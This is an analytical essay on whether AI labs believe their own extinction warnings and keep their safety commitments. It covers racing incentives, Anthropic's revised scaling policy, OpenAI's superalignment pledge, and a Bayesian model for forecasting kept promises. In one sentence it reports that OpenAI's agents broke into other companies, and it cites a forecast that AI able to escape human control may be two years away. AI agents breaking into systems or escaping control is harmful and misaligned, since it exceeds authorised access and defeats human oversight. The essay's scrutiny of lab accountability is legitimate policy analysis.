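Judo also requires that the speaker be unable to stop, not just unwilling. But the labs' record shows that they can slow down alone for a while without ruin. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Anthropic held back Mythos for months and later delayed a large training run, yet Karpf still described it in September as winning the race. Perhaps the labs couldn't slow down for two years, but then they should say so, and say roughly how much they think they could slow down without ruin.

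### How the robbery differs from the race

The comparison with the train is too favorable to the labs in several ways. For one, the robber doesn't pay the passengers to stay seated, whereas the labs stand to make money from building AI. Anthropic was valued at close to $1 trillion before it went public, and it was preparing to tell investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. A passenger who earned money for every minute of the robbery might sincerely believe that resistance was futile, but the other passengers would be wise to check his claim.

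A lab that races makes the danger worse, because its rivals speed up to match it. Al Gore also contributes to climate change when he flies, but he doesn't design the planes. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before quitting in the summer of 2026, argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company has made the danger worse by pushing the frontier itself, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and helping Chinese developers, who train their own models on Claude's outputs.

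The passengers also didn't know about the robber when they boarded, whereas at least one lab founder, Sam Altman, had written before he started building AI that it might be the greatest threat to humanity.

A less obvious difference is what it would take to get everyone to act. Once a passenger is sure that the others will rush the robber, joining them is fairly safe, so a shout of "now!" may be enough. Axios calls the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, which is harder to escape. If a lab is sure that all its rivals will slow down, it has even more reason to race, since it could take the whole market. The labs would therefore need inspectors and penalties to hold each other to an agreement to slow down.

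Outsiders can test a lab's claim that it is trapped in the race by looking at whether it supports checks that could catch it cheating on a slowdown. A lab that really wants a way out should want those checks. Agreeing that everybody ought to slow down is weaker evidence because it is easy.

### The calls to slow down

Several labs have now agreed publicly that everyone should slow down. On 4 June 2026, in a report on AI that builds AI, Anthropic became the first leading lab to ask explicitly for a worldwide pause mechanism. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* compared this request to arms control. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic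 CEO Dario Amodei's call* (Gupta, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been "a primary topic" of recent discussions at OpenAI.

In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had told *Scientific American* that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk's endorsement doesn't prove Giansiracusa wrong, because people give up very little by calling for joint action they don't expect to happen.

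*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps. In the first, each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way. In the third, democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The other two bind nobody until others join. Both Aikin's passenger and an insincere one would propose conditional steps like these, so proposing them does not show whether a lab believes its own warnings.

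Karpf objects that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic. A slowdown tends to preserve the existing ranking of labs, and Anthropic was in front. Amodei himself says one merit of coordination is that labs could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf also doubts the one step that Anthropic took alone, which was to give evaluators desks at the company. He argues that bank supervisors get results because the government puts them there and can impose enormous fines. He expects that evaluators working at Anthropic for a fifth of its employees' pay will eventually apply for jobs there.

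It's harder to explain why companies that were behind would support a plan that would keep them behind. They may be frightened too, or they may have hoped the leader would slow down first. A lab's disclosures are better evidence of what it believes than its endorsements. Zarkesh was impressed that OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses when competitors hadn't promised to do the same. These figures measure how well a model predicts text, and labs normally guard them closely. Publishing them could help labs agree on a speed limit and check that everyone was keeping to it. Zarkesh adds that OpenAI may think this kind of limit would suit it better than other kinds. Even so, a lab that feels trapped in the race should be more willing to give away a trade secret than one that doesn't believe its own warnings.

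### Safer hands and greater benefits

Anthropic says it is trapped in a race, but Amodei also says it has looked for a middle way between leaving AI to others and building it recklessly. The company tries to show that a lab can be careful and still succeed commercially. He argues that other labs then have to compete on safety, which is why he wants to lead this "race to the top" from the frontier.

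An example with invented numbers shows what the argument assumes. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.20 if a rival builds the most advanced AI first and 0.10 if the lab does. If the lab would have a 0.40 chance of coming first, joining the race lowers the overall risk from 0.20 to 0.16.

Now suppose the careful lab's presence makes every lab hurry, which adds 0.05 to the risk whoever wins. The total risk becomes 0.40 × 0.15 + 0.60 × 0.25, or 0.21, and the world would have been slightly safer without the careful lab. But if the lab's example also makes its rivals more careful and takes 0.05 off the risk when one of them wins, the total falls to 0.18, and joining once again makes the world safer.

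The case for being at the frontier depends on how much a lab speeds up its rivals and how much it improves their conduct. Nobody has measured either, so a lab can sincerely believe its warnings and still misjudge whether it does more good than harm. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting precedents on safety and transparency but still finds its net effect hard to justify.

If three labs each race because they believe they are the most careful, at least two are mistaken about themselves. A lab that sincerely makes this argument should also be willing to come second to a more careful company. Calvin's list of complaints includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Taken literally, that means the company would not give way to any rival, however careful. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed that this was one of several things the company could have handled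 better.

Then there are the benefits. Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. It's easy to see how someone with that experience could sincerely fear AI and build it anyway. Surgeons operate on patients who may die on the table. (Surgeons ask the patient first, which the labs have not done.)

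But the benefits of AI are a much better reason to build it than to hurry. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion alive. Even if finished AI ended all death overnight, less than 1 percent of the people now living would die during a year's delay. Counting only their lives, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction, which Hubinger thinks is above 10 percent, by one percentage point.

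A lab could escape this conclusion by arguing that delay would not make AI safer. Amodei used to think so. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He now thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk". On his current view, the benefits no longer justify going at full speed, so he has to cite competition to explain why his company doesn't slow down much further on its own.

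### Bent judgement

He also thought a slowdown was pointless when Anthropic was behind, and decided it was urgent when the company was ahead. The models had changed in between, so an honest observer could have made the same switch. But someone whose interests had unconsciously influenced his judgement would probably have made it too.

Several critics find this explanation more convincing than hype. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and cites as evidence that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale. In June, *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argued that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively. A company that thinks it is the only responsible one can justify nearly anything that keeps it ahead.

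Zarkesh gives an insider's account of how this happened. He writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should do research to make models more capable at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. He was disturbed by how strong a reason people needed before they would risk falling behind. He also noticed that the company's case for racing depended on distrusting its rivals, OpenAI above all, so that "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions."

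Zarkesh's argument is persuasive, partly because he is sympathetic to the company. He thinks Amodei cares immensely about the world, and he praises the company for delaying its next big training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Those decisions are evidence against the bleakest version of his theory, in which the lab's judgement always bends towards the business. He may also have exchanged one set of biases for another, since he formed some of his views over three months of talking to AI safety people, journalists and employees of other labs.

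Biased judgement can explain almost anything a company does, so the explanation needs a test. The best test is probably whether the company's policy changes mostly go in one direction. Honest revisions of a difficult policy should include some that make it stricter and some that make it looser. If nearly all of them benefit the business, that pattern matters more than the reasons given for each change.

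If this explanation is right, it doesn't undermine the warning. People who want to keep building AI have a motive to believe that the danger is small, so if they warn of extinction anyway, the warning is more likely to be too mild than too strong. Outsiders should instead discount the lab's opinion of its own models, which bias would make too favorable, and its opinion of its rivals, which bias would make too harsh.

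### What would a sincere racer do?

Under four of the five explanations, a lab can race and still believe its own warnings, but only if it does more than race. Soares argues that leaders who say they can't stop the race must do everything in their power to change the circumstances.

It is a lot to ask a lab to do everything it can to bring about the collective action it says it wants. A lab that spent all its money on campaigning would soon have no models, and perhaps no influence. A weaker demand is easier to defend and still rules out some conduct. A lab that is sincere about its reasons for racing should take the steps that would help a lot and require little sacrifice, and it shouldn't undermine the collective action it says it wants. Answering Cooper's question plainly would have been one of the easier steps, because telling people that things will probably be fine gives them less reason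 to act together.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer CA23 tries to infer what Anthropic wants from its choices, ignoring its statements, a method economists call revealed preference. CA23 concludes that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. Anthropic would then let AI improve itself the rest of the way and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that secures the world against dangerous AI.

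The essay calls this strategy deeply flawed but grants that it is one of very few fully worked-out plans for reaching lasting safety, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. CA23 also says that Anthropic's present models are obviously better aligned than OpenAI's, and that the company has probably made some of its competitors more careful. It concedes that the strategy might be the best available if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible, which is an uncomfortable defence for a company that keeps warning about that risk. This suggests that racing may be evidence about how worried a lab is, even when it is poor evidence about whether the lab is worried at all. Amodei's description of the risk as "not all that high" and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent are both compatible with a sincere warning, but they would justify very different speeds of development.

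CA23 objects that the lead Anthropic would need for a pause is likely to be too short. It expects that lead to be less than a month, which will be easy to check as events unfold. A lab can pause only for as long as its lead lasts, so if CA23 is right, the planned pause would end when the alignment research had barely begun. More generally, the same conduct can fit several strategies, and until a pause is due, a lab that plans to race now and pause later looks the same as one that will never pause.

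Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks that critics who attack labs for hypocrisy often punish the wrong kind. *Reformative Hypocrisy, and Paying Close Enough Attention to Selectively Reward It* considers a lab that says nobody should be allowed to build human-level AI without regulation. If the lab builds the AI anyway, says so openly, and uses its money and position to push for regulation, Critch calls this reformative hypocrisy and thinks it may do more good than not building at all. If the lab builds the AI and says that regulation is hopeless, it is being honest, but he calls its hypocrisy erosive because it weakens the norm against building without regulation. He considers dishonest hypocrisy the worst, whether a lab feigns abstinence by building in secret or feigns opposition by building openly and calling for regulation while covertly working to confuse and undermine the regulators.

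Critch compares reformative hypocrisy to the feedback loops that keep body temperature stable, in which a disturbance triggers its own correction. The comparison holds only if the correction is large enough to offset the disturbance. A lab that spends a hundred dollars on faster AI for every dollar it spends on regulation is mostly adding to the problem, even if it is honest about what it is doing.

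A lab that feigns opposition is hard to tell from a sincere one because both build in the open, warn the public and ask for laws. They differ in what their lobbyists say once a bill is proposed. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says tech companies' paid lobbyists have long contradicted the companies' public messages, and he points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Anthropic's leaked draft bill raised a similar suspicion. Racing doesn't show whether either company is sincere, since all the hypocrites Critch describes race. Outsiders learn much more when a lab opposes a workable version of the rule it asked for.

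### If every lab were insincere

If no lab executive believed that AI could cause extinction, the warning would lose some support, but people outside the labs also make it. According to Axios, AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres led the campaign for a slowdown before the labs' own scientists took it up. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who doesn't work for any of the labs, is one of the most prominent people to warn of extinction. Soares has been trying to persuade the labs not to build superintelligence, so his warnings are unlikely to be a way of advertising it.

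Outsiders are not perfectly disinterested. Nonprofits that warn about AI raise money by doing so, and researchers who have staked their reputations on a danger may be slow to notice evidence against it. Outsiders also disagree with each other. Khlaaf, who has no AI model to sell, thinks that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harm. A reader still has to weigh their arguments, but can do so without deciding whether Amodei is a hypocrite. If those arguments had already persuaded her, learning that the labs' statements were worthless as evidence would change her mind very little.

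Someone who stopped believing the labs would still have plenty of reasons to fear advanced AI, but would have a much poorer idea of how soon to expect it. In its June report, Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, and suggested that an AI able to escape human control might be two years away. Outsiders can't count the lines of code themselves. Other disclosures are safer to rely on. For example, OpenAI's admission that its agents had broken into other companies was embarrassing, and Hugging Face could have contradicted it. But the labs hold most of the evidence about how fast AI is speeding up its own development.

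## What do broken and rewritten commitments show about the next one?

Outsiders can check a lab's warning against the views of people who don't work there, but not its promise about what it will do next year, because only the lab can decide that. To judge the promise, they have to rely on the lab's incentives, its word and how it treated its earlier promises.

Management scholars call this kind of reliance trust. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. They give three grounds for trust: ability (skill at the task in question), benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, apart from any profit), and integrity (keeping to principles that this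 person finds acceptable).

Different promises require outsiders to trust different things about a lab. If a lab promises that nobody will steal its models, they mostly need to trust its ability. If it promises to hold back a profitable model, they need to trust its integrity or benevolence, since any company is capable of not releasing something. A theft would therefore be a good reason to doubt the lab's next security promise, but a poor reason to doubt its next promise to hold back a model.

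A lab could meet the definition of integrity by faithfully following the principle of always doing what it honestly thinks is best at the time. That principle is little help to someone who needs to know now what the lab will do in two years.

### How a sincere promise goes bad

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a plan can be the best one when someone announces it but not when the time comes to carry it out, even if the planner's goals never change. Economists call this time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams to protect houses there. Once the houses are built, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so the government builds the dams, and people who foresee this ignore the announcement.

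A lab can get into the same position. Suppose that promising to spend heavily on safety research earns it goodwill worth 10, because researchers want to work there and regulators relax, and that keeping the promise will cost 6 two years later. Making and keeping the promise leaves the lab 4 better off than saying nothing, so it can promise sincerely. But two years later it already has the goodwill, and it compares the 6 it would have to spend with what it would lose by breaking the promise. If it would lose only 3, it breaks the promise.

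Outsiders who understand this won't grant the goodwill, so the lab loses a bargain it wanted. To get the bargain back, it has to make the penalty for breaking the promise greater than 6, for example by signing a contract or backing a law that would bind it.

So asking whether Sam Altman or Dario Amodei means a promise when he makes it is less useful than asking what his company will have to give up to keep it when it falls due, and what the company would lose by breaking it.

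### Is trust just more evidence?

Someone might object that the trust-based reading is the same as the evidential reading. On this view, a broken promise matters only as evidence that leads the outsider to lower her estimate of the lab's reliability.

The evidential and trust-based readings use the same arithmetic, but the first is about whether a lab's claim is true and the second is about whether to depend on its word. If a lab promises its safety team computers and doesn't deliver them, that is almost no evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous, but it tells a researcher who is thinking of joining the team a lot about whether to rely on the lab's promises.

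Whether to rely on a lab's promise should depend on the stakes as well as on how likely the lab is to keep it. Suppose someone thinks a lab has a 0.69 chance of keeping its next promise, and that the effort of checking for herself is equivalent to 1 unit of harm. If a broken promise would do her 2 units of harm, her expected loss from taking the lab's word is 0.31 × 2, or 0.62 units, so checking isn't worth it. If it would do her 100 units of harm, her expected loss is 31 units and she should check, even though her evidence about the lab is the same.

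A lab that commits to a pause also takes on a moral obligation that it would not have if it had only predicted that it would probably pause. The philosopher Annette Baier illustrated this difference in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) with Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. If he had promised to walk past at half past three, they would have had grounds to complain.

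### Five ways to depart from a commitment

Critics tend to treat every change of course alike. *Artificial Guarantees*, a collection of inconsistencies at OpenAI and Anthropic by the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts Altman's earlier remark that AI going badly could mean "lights out for all of us" with his later claim that his worst fear was the effect on industry. He may have changed his mind or only his message, but he had never made a commitment to keep the earlier view.

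Even when a lab has made a promise, the way it departs from that promise can affect what to expect of its next one. Suppose a lab promises to publish a safety report within 30 days of releasing any model, unless publication would help attackers.

| What the lab does | Kind of departure | What to expect of its next promise |
|---|---|---|
| It releases a model and never publishes a report | Breaking the commitment | The lab will keep it if that is convenient |
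| It publishes on day 90 | Missing the deadline | The lab will probably deliver, but later than it says |
| It withholds the report because publication really would help attackers | Using a stated exception | Much the same as before |
| With no release planned, it announces that reports will now take 90 days, and explains why | Rewriting openly before the commitment binds | The lab will keep it until it changes its mind, and will say when it does |
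| The week before a release, it changes "30" to "90" on its website and tells nobody | Rewriting quietly | The terms may change as soon as they matter, so keep a copy |

Labs prefer to say they rewrote a commitment, while critics prefer to say they broke it. A fair test is whether people who relied on the promise heard about the change while they could still do something about it. Notice helps a regulator who was about to drop a bill because the labs had promised to regulate themselves, but not someone who took a job at the lab two years earlier because of the promise.

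### OpenAI, Google and xAI

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. The team's leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had never delivered the 20 percent and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute.

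OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into the rest of its research, and Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. In the company's defense, the four years had barely begun, and safety work elsewhere at OpenAI could in principle count toward the pledge. But OpenAI published no figures at the time that would have let anyone check. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI broke its commitment. The case also closely resembles the flood plain example. The pledge helped attract researchers in 2023, and by the time they asked for the computers, OpenAI also needed them to serve ChatGPT's customers.

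The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, and because the company's supply was growing fast, the promised amount was a shrinking share of the total. A company gives outsiders more reason for doubt when it breaks a promise that is getting easier to keep than when rising costs get in the way.

Google's case is more ambiguous. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to assess the risks of their models before deploying them and to be open with the public about how they did so. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and limitations. Google said that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the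 card when the model became generally available. It published one about three weeks after the release, and critics found it short on detail.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaching the Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. According to TIME, the company also said it had given the institute access only after the model's release.

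The Seoul commitments let companies withhold information that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets, but they make no exception for experimental models, and Google was offering this one to the public. Google therefore seems to have relied on an exception it wrote itself, which is closer to a quiet rewrite than to the third row of the table. Still, "breach" is a strong word, because the commitments set no deadline for publishing test results and the three-week delay probably did little harm, so the main lesson for outsiders is that they should ask Google for publication dates.

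xAI, Elon Musk's company, did have a date. The companies that signed at Seoul had promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI published a draft at the time of the summit. It applied only to future models that the company had not yet begun to develop, and xAI said that a revised version would follow within three months. May came and went without one. The company released Grok 4, its strongest model so far, in July, and published the finished framework on 20 August, more than three months late. It does not seem to have explained the delay.

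xAI's delay was more serious than an ordinary missed deadline because a safety framework is meant to govern decisions about releasing models, and xAI made a major one without it. If xAI had released nothing in the meantime, outsiders could simply add three months to its next estimate.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its RSP, published in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or to delay releasing new ones, whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. It added in a note that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company described the RSP's rules as ones "we are unilaterally adopting" and the pause as perhaps their most notable part.

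Twenty months later, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still used firm language. It called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable.

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, divides the company's old promises into two groups. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining its existing protections against people who want help with chemical and biological weapons. The second covers stronger measures that it recommends to the whole industry, but it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

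Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker than theirs. "Highly capable" means, roughly, that the model could compress two years of AI progress into one.

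The old promise always had an exception, as defenders of the change point out, but the exception grew. Williams and Freund trace the exception's history in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it covered any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that in such a case it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", but would then acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

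Anthropic did not use this exception in 2026. It says the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals carry on, "has not yet arisen". The change therefore belongs in the fourth row of the table, as an open rewrite made before the commitment constrained Anthropic. The change also went further than the exception. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old exception applied when somebody else crossed a threshold first, whereas Anthropic is now willing to be the first to cross one.

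### The defence

Anthropic (2026) published its reasons on the same day, mainly the familiar argument that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone, since the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and denied that the company was making a U-turn. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

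The company had also hoped that it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold, and that it could use this to persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead it found what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended. Meanwhile US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for later levels may also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND says that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

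Anthropic adds that it could have kept the promise on paper by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them. It chose instead to admit the problem before reaching those levels. It replaced the promise with a public roadmap of safety goals and with reports every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. When Nathan Calvin listed the change among his complaints in October, Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz.

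Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also justified the change on grounds of honesty. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop, so it had a powerful reason not to announce it. This is a good argument, and it oddly implies that weakening the commitment may have made Anthropic's assurances easier for outsiders to believe. An assurance that a model is below the threshold is weak evidence if saying anything else would ruin the company.

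Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but mostly came to agree with it. They think Anthropic had three options if it couldn't make a model safe enough: pause and fall behind, invoke the exception and argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even if it wasn't, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last. They also stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

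### The criticism

Most of the critics Mowshowitz quotes don't want Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he argues that people who break promises should answer for it even when breaking them is right, and that Anthropic had profited from this promise.

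Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. When someone complained online that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that they would never move. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues that the company used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to hard rules.

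Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and supports the new version, accepts much of this. He writes that the early text and his colleagues' statements gave "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than he now thinks made sense. He says this showed poor judgement and includes himself among those who acted poorly. He is less sure that the promise weakened the case for regulation, because he thinks it was meant to show that such rules could work and so make laws more likely.

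Some critics count this as Anthropic's second reversal. Ruben Bloom says that in 2022 Anthropic employees told him not to worry because the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. He says that when it did, they pointed to the RSP instead. ControlAI's collection also includes the reversal on capabilities, citing Anthropic's 2024 release of a model it advertised as raising the industry bar. Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic may never have made the earlier promise explicitly. But he thinks the company knew what people believed, knew that some were choosing jobs because of it, and did not correct them.

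Other objections are about the future. Mowshowitz expects "you should see the other guy" to become an excuse for nearly anything. Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, fears a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no threshold ever sets off an alarm. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. If collective action is the real problem, they say, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for stronger laws than it has been.

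### How much should the rewrite count?

The defence is a good argument that the new policy is better than the old one, but a weaker answer to the complaint about trust. Anthropic had already considered competition in 2023, and wrote then that its rivals' conduct was no excuse. The slow pace of government and the ambiguous tests were more of a surprise in 2026, but if a commitment holds only while its author's forecasts come true, people can rely on it little more than on the forecasts.

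Thomas says that staff could read early discussion of something like the new policy in January 2025. In May of that year, the company published a version of the RSP that still called it a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models. The early discussion doesn't mean the company had already decided on the change, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved it only shortly before its release. Even so, anyone who relied on the promise in the second half of 2025 did so while the company was thinking of dropping it.

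Anthropic gave notice before the promise came due, but after it had received most of the goodwill from making it. Kydland and Prescott's government could do the same by announcing that it was reconsidering its policy against building dams after people had built their houses. Giving notice is still much better than breaking the promise when it comes due. Anthropic announced the change, published both versions and explained its reasons, so outsiders know what it now promises.

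A smaller change from 2025 may be worse evidence. On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of safeguards, known as ASL-3, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously made an explicit exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic recorded the change in its public log and gave reasons, including that few employees could steal a model and that the main threats at this level didn't depend on theft. But the change came days before the standard took effect, and with far less explanation than version 3, which puts it somewhere between the last two rows of the table.

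If a lab's judgement were biased, its revisions would mostly suit the business. The revisions logged in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which runs to version 3.4 in July 2026, are mixed. Since February the company has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. It has also required itself to disclose when it redacts a risk report. But it now shows complete reports to at least 200 employees instead of to all regular-clearance staff. It has also decided that a model does not cross the threshold for automated research if overall AI progress is steady, even if progress would have been far slower without the model's help.

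Anthropic has tightened its policy roughly as often as it has weakened it. But the changes that tightened it put little burden on the company, and the promise it dropped in February was the one that could have burdened it most.

Anthropic's critics disagree about how the company should describe its new rules. Habryka wants it to stop saying "committed" and say "intending", while Thomas suggests "committed to under this policy". With either wording, an outsider can reasonably expect Anthropic to publish its next risk report. She should be much less confident that Anthropic will keep its promise to delay a model when the company has a clear lead, because Anthropic itself will decide whether it does.

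Of the four companies, Anthropic departed from its commitment in the most considerate way. Labs still have a reason to make firm promises like the one it dropped, because the public seems to trust them more than hedged ones.

### Sixteen companies, thirty questions

We can't tell how often labs keep their commitments from four cases that critics chose because something went wrong. The most systematic attempt to find out is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen companies signed eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, including commitments to test models, protect them from theft and report their limits.

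The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. They looked for evidence in each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed about a year after most of the others, came last with 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that followed two months later averaged 45. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

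A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so these figures don't show the share of promises kept. For most of the commitments, the companies had never promised to publish evidence. A company might have excellent security and sensibly keep quiet about it. Some commitments also made little sense for some signatories, such as firms that mostly don't build models. Conversely, many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they don't make any.

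The method can also produce scores that are too high. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports, and gave credit for a good step even when a company was doing something that contradicted it. So OpenAI got its point for advancing safety research even though it dissolved its superalignment team during the period they studied. The researchers argue that companies should report what they did about each promise in a form that outsiders can verify. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the promises changed anything or the companies just promised what they were already doing.

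The pattern of the answers is more revealing than the totals, because the companies did best where the promise coincided with their interests. All 16 had reported what their models can do, which also helps sell them. Only Anthropic had documented a programme for detecting threats from its own staff, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share information with the government.

### From a record to a forecast

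An outsider can roughly forecast whether a lab will keep its next promise by counting the ones it has kept and broken. Suppose she starts out as confident as if she had already seen the lab keep 8 out of 10 promises. She then looks at the record and finds six actual promises that have come due, three kept and three broken. Adding these to the imagined ten gives 11 kept out of 16, so her estimate falls from 0.80 to 11/16, or about 0.69.

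The larger the imaginary record she starts with, the less new evidence changes her estimate. If she had started with 4 promises kept out of 5, which is also 0.80, the same six promises would have lowered her estimate to 7/11, or 0.64. If she had started with 80 out of 100, it would have fallen only to 0.78.

She also has to decide what counts as broken. She might count a late report as half a promise kept, so if one of the three broken promises was only late, her estimate would rise to 11.5/16, or 0.72. If the lab used a stated exception that really applied, she should leave that promise out. Promises the lab openly rewrote are the hardest to score. The lab hasn't broken them when they fall due, but if she leaves them out, a lab could keep a perfect record by cancelling every promise just before its due date.

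The biggest problem is that the calculation treats all promises alike. Suppose the three promises the lab kept were easy to keep, such as publishing a blog post about its principles, and the three it broke were hard to keep. If she keeps a separate tally for each kind and starts both at 8 out of 10, her estimate is 11/13, or 0.85, for the next easy promise and 8/13, or 0.62, for the next hard one. Starting both tallies at the same point is generous to the lab, because most people would expect a company to keep fewer of its hard promises.

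Even a perfect record of keeping easy promises would be very weak evidence that a lab is principled. Suppose a lab is equally likely to be principled or opportunistic. A principled lab keeps 98 percent of the promises that are easy to keep and 90 percent of the hard ones. An opportunistic lab keeps 95 percent of the easy ones, because it has no reason to break them, but only 30 percent of the hard ones. These invented numbers give the following results.

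| What she has seen | Chance that the lab is principled | Chance that it keeps its next expensive promise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Ten cheap promises kept | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| One expensive promise kept | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ten cheap promises kept, one expensive promise broken | 0.16 | 0.40 |

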